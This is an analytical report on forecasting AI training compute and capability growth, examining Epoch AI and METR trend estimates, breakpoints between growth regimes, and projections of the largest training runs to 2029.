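| Model | Released | Predicted, doubling every 9.9 months (FLOP) | Predicted, doubling every 5.7 months (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
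|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Projections from the large-scale trend underestimate training compute by a factor of about 7 for GPT-4, 9 for Gemini Ultra and 23 for Grok 4. Even the shortest doubling time in the trend's 95% range, 7.7 months, gives only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 4, which is too low by a factor of nearly 7.

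The match in the other column is closer than the method could be expected to produce. It also doesn't support the paper's forecast for the largest models, because the paper had assigned the 5.7-month rate to regular-scale models. Someone who accepted the three eras in 2022 would have classed GPT-3 as large-scale and used the large-scale rate, which gave the wrong forecast.

The result also depends on the starting model. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from October 2021 with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the faster, regular-scale rate gives 2 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 and the slower, large-scale rate gives 2 × 10²⁵. The faster rate is still closer to the estimate for Grok 4, but it no longer matches it exactly. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, the slower rate is closer. It gives a little under half the Grok 4 estimate, while the faster rate overshoots it more than 50-fold. These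 projections use the 2022 dataset's figure for AlphaGo Zero of about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the paper's own comparison with GPT-3 implies. Epoch AI has since cut that figure sharply, so the AlphaGo Zero result now carries little weight, but a forecaster in 2022 could not have known about the revision.

The estimates for the later models are uncertain too. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The error range for such estimates is wide enough to include both predictions for GPT-4. For Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI combined some known hardware details with a guess based on the model's benchmark scores. For the slower rate to be right, however, all three estimates would have to be too high, by a factor that grows over time.

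### How far can anyone check the current rate?

Epoch AI's headline estimate in *Trends in AI* (2026) is that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate covers the five largest models at each date and has a 90% range of 4x to 6x. For all notable models since 2010, the summary gives 4.4x a year, while the regression behind it gives 4.7x.

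These rates describe the largest training runs, which no longer always produce the best models. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in which stage of training gained most from extra compute. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the post-training that follows. From about September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model soon.

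Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, or growth of under 1.6x a year, while the largest runs grew about 5x. Epoch AI expected this gap to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

It is hard to tell whether the largest runs have kept growing at the same pace since then, because there are now almost no estimates of their training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that developers had reported no figure for any model on a timeline of leading systems. Almost none of the models from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. About half of notable models in general have no figure, according to Ritchie's account of Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch AI data from November 2026. Ritchie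 argues that companies could publish the missing figures in a day, since regulators already require them to track training compute.

Reasoning models helped to open this gap. When developers stopped publishing details of model size and hardware, Epoch AI began to infer training compute from benchmark scores, by fitting a curve to models whose compute it knew. In tests on known models, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't work for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. Of 33 models that Epoch AI believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only one of the other figures, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI also gives two different figures for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this list and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in its table of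 notable models.

The headline figure itself seems to reflect the shortage. Epoch AI says frontier training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth would take 5.7 years, from January 2020 to autumn 2025, but Epoch AI last updated the figure in November 2026. In 2026 it still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. The rate is therefore measured up to about the second half of 2025 and extrapolated after that. If it has held, the largest run by November 2026 would be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but there is no published estimate to check this against.

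An earlier projection is equally hard to check. Epoch AI extended its trends to about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and its table listed three by September 2025. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 Transformer news article, Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, whereas under the 5x trend total training compute would pass that level in about December 2025. Post-training could explain some of the difference, but hardly a delay of a year or more.

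Spending gives an indirect check on the growth of training compute. You's analysis finds that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year since 2023, so the two companies' computing capacity should be growing by very roughly 4.5x to 6x a year. That is enough to support 5x annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, provided those runs take a constant share of the total. But the share can change, because the same money also pays for experiments and for answering users' requests. OpenAI's final training run shrank with GPT-5 even though its total compute grew.

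## How are growth regimes used to forecast AI, and where does the method fail?

A regime-based forecast treats a trend as a series of periods with roughly constant growth and extends the latest one. In full, the method has six steps:

1. Choose the population, such as all notable models or the ten largest at each date.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity within each period.
3. Test each proposed breakpoint against a single unbroken line, with a penalty for the extra flexibility.
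4. Look for a cause of the break, such as a new technique or a change in funding.
5. Extend the current regime from the latest data.
6. Put a probability distribution on the date when that regime ends, and choose a growth rate for the years after it.

### How long can six-month doubling last?

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* (2022), by Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, is mainly about the sixth step. They asked when training compute would stop doubling every six months and return to roughly its pre-2010 rate, a doubling about every 20 months. They expected this slowdown because such fast growth depends on rising budgets, and spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

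They updated a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey to get three scenarios, and weighted them by their own judgement:

| Scenario | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 5% |

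The authors then simulated 10,000 paths, each with its own randomly drawn reversion date R and its own resampled growth rates. Growth on each path fades gradually:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1−w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. Its stated value at the reversion date is ½, but the formula gives 0.61, which makes the doubling time on that date about 10 months. The reversion date is therefore partway through the slowdown.

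The median path reaches 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁸ in 2030. It passes 10³⁴·³⁶ FLOP in August 2046, with a 95% range from 2039 to 2060. That amount of compute is the median of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, made by analogy with biology, of what a model with transformative effects might need. The results, presented as "projections, not predictions", leave out improvements in algorithms.

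So far the projections have been too low. The median path reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, less than a third of what Grok 4 used. Grok 4 had already reached the bottom of the 95% range for 2030. The bearish scenario also assumed slower progress in chips than has occurred. Epoch AI has measured an improvement of 49% a year in computation per dollar since 2023. At that rate, the cost of computation falls tenfold in about six years, which is between the middle and bullish scenarios.

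*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a CSET report that shares its title with OpenAI's analysis, examined how long the trend could last before it became too expensive. It extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the largest training run at Google's cloud rates. That run would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Cheaper computing would delay the last date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Because growth is so fast, even a tenfold error in the cost would shift the date by only 11 months.

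The argument proves that growth of about 11.5x a year could not continue until 2026, but not when growth would slow or what the new rate would be. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might already have done so, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute on the trend line for its release date. They also concluded that AI progress would have to rely more on algorithms than on scaling, and that policymakers should prioritize developing researchers over outspending rivals on compute. Those conclusions depended on the growth rate in the next regime, which turned out to be about 5x a year.

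The same argument limits slower growth much less. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the cost of hardware for the largest training run roughly triples each year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. If it kept tripling, it would not pass today's US GDP until the mid-2030s.

### A forecast to January 2029

The following forecast is this report's own calculation. It starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and extends three and a half years at the current growth rate from Epoch AI, 5x a year with a range of 4x to 6x.

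| Growth until January 2027 | Growth after January 2027 | Largest run in January 2029 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 5x a year | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 4x | 4x | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| 6x | 6x | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 5x | 2.5x | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 5x | 1.5x | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The slower rates are based on hardware trends. New chip capacity has been growing about 2.5x a year, and better chips alone would increase compute roughly 1.5x a year on a constant budget.

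An error in the slope changes the forecast by about a factor of two in either direction. A break in January 2027 lowers it by a factor of 4 or 11, depending on the growth rate after the break, so in this example the next break matters more than the error in the slope. This depends on when the break happens, because a break to 2.5x a year in January 2028 would only halve the forecast, about the same effect as growth of 4x a year instead of 5x throughout.

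The starting point is also an estimate. In the data published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI assumed that xAI had reused the pre-training of its earlier model Grok 3 and added between 10% and 100% as much compute for reinforcement learning. The high and low cases differ by a factor of about 1.7, not counting any error in the Grok 3 figure.

### What could end the current regime?

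Training compute can grow because chips get faster, because developers use more of them, or because they train for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, these factors grew by 1.41x, 1.69x and 1.53x a year, respectively. Training time is the hardest of the three to keep increasing, because a developer who trains one model for several years is stuck with ageing chips and methods while competitors start later with better ones.

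Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* takes one year as the limit on the length of a training run. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around March 2029, with a 90% range from February 2028 to November 2030, although the analysis's overview gives a range of 2026 to 2036. Compute would then grow 3.2x a year instead of 4.8x, unless developers added chips faster.

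The limit on training time could be shorter. In Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario, runs should not last more than six months. The largest runs would reach that limit about 20 months earlier, in mid-2027, which would lower the forecast for January 2029 to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is half the forecast if the trend continues unbroken, so even this early limit would lower the forecast less than the breaks in the table.

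The supply of chips could impose a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. At those rates, a combined share of 20% would reach 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

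After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Maintaining 4x growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI concludes that the industry will enter "a new regime" within a few years, though it calls its estimates of each company's compute tentative. The limit would arrive sooner if Google, Meta and xAI increased their shares at the same time.

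These forecasts matter for regulation that relies on compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass various thresholds. It forecast the compute of the largest training run and assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The number falls to 61 if spending on the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and few developers compete at that level, and rises to 528 in the most aggressive scenario.

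Epoch AI lowered its spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030. A break in the growth trend would weaken the forecast of the largest training run more than it would weaken the policy conclusion that regulators who keep a fixed threshold will have to deal with many more models in every scenario. Even 61 models would be about twenty times the number listed by September 2025.

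### Have AI capabilities sped up?

Forecasters now apply the same method to what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 150.

Epoch AI's first analysis of the index used the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, and tested 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend's slope. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. This model scored 3.4 points better than a single straight line on the BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

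This advantage is fragile. The BIC penalty for the break date is only 2.8 points, even though Epoch AI picked the date from thousands of candidates. Adding the penalty for one more adjustable quantity would cut the advantage to 0.6 points, which is negligible.

The April 2024 breakpoint is also misleading about the cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI now fits two separate lines, one rising 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and one rising 14 points a year for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced on 12 September 2024. The 90% range for the breakpoint ended on 19 August, before any reasoning models had come out. The breakpoint probably came too early because scores jumped suddenly. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the other one. A single bent line can't jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher scores.

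Mixing the two groups can also distort the growth rate. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, the record rose by 12.7 points, a rate of about 26 points a year. That is much steeper than either group's line, because the comparison starts with a non-reasoning model and ends with a reasoning model. OpenAI's comparison of AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero had the same weakness.

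*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides stronger evidence for a real acceleration. It tested eight curves by how well they predicted the capabilities of later models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures of capability.

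Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a sharp break. On the fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. This may be because the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

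### How short is too short?

Forecasters extend the current regime, which usually has the least data. Epoch AI fitted its line for reasoning models to 13 records up to June 2026. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. The score was about six points above the line, equal to five months of progress, and at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but called the score "just one data point". Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index since fitting the line, though this moved recent models' scores by only about a point.

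A possible break in October 2025 has larger consequences. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's scores on an index called AECI had been improving 1.9 times as fast since that month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities more broadly had been improving at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x.

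One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on such an estimate. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. But METR's range extends well below a doubling, and the ratio depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

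Epoch AI's scores for the whole industry show how easily a single model can create an apparent break at that date. From September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the record for reasoning models rose 1.06 points a month. From then until June 2026 it rose 1.51 points a month, an apparent acceleration of 40%. But GPT-5 Pro scored two points below the trend line, and if it had scored on the line, the two rates would have been almost identical. This doesn't refute METR's finding, which concerns one company and draws on other evidence.

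The shortest regime may be in OpenAI's spending on coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' usage has recently been doubling about every month. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the underlying chart, in which the median researcher's daily spending levelled off at $150 to $165 in July 2026, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison guessed that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the rise was a one-time increase rather than a new growth rate. Monthly doubling cannot last long in any case, because another year of it would bring spending to about $2.5 million per researcher per day.

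METR's time horizons provide a longer series. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing 10x a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same pace, up from about 3x a year before 2024. It also forecasts that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending, because developers could then no longer expand it much faster than their total budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but because the forecast gives a cause, people can watch reinforcement learning's share of spending for signs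 of it.

The growth rate of time horizons seems robust within the benchmark. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

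A growth regime in benchmark results may be a poor guide to the pace of practical work, even when the fit is good. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

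### The cost of ignoring a break

Fitting one line to the whole history avoids these problems, but it fails badly when a break is real. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a single trend for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, with growth of 3.3x a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). By October, Epoch AI had split the series into a surge of about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and growth of 2.5x a year since 2024. If growth continues at 2.5x, extending the single line for two years would overestimate new capacity by a factor of 1.7.

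Missing the break around 2010 would have caused a far larger error. If training compute had kept doubling every 21.3 months from its 2010 level, a typical model in early 2022 would have used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The actual trend had reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

The chip series also shows that forecasters can be late to recognise a break. Epoch AI was still publishing a single trend line two years after growth had slowed. It now sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has slowed again since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, show up in the figures.
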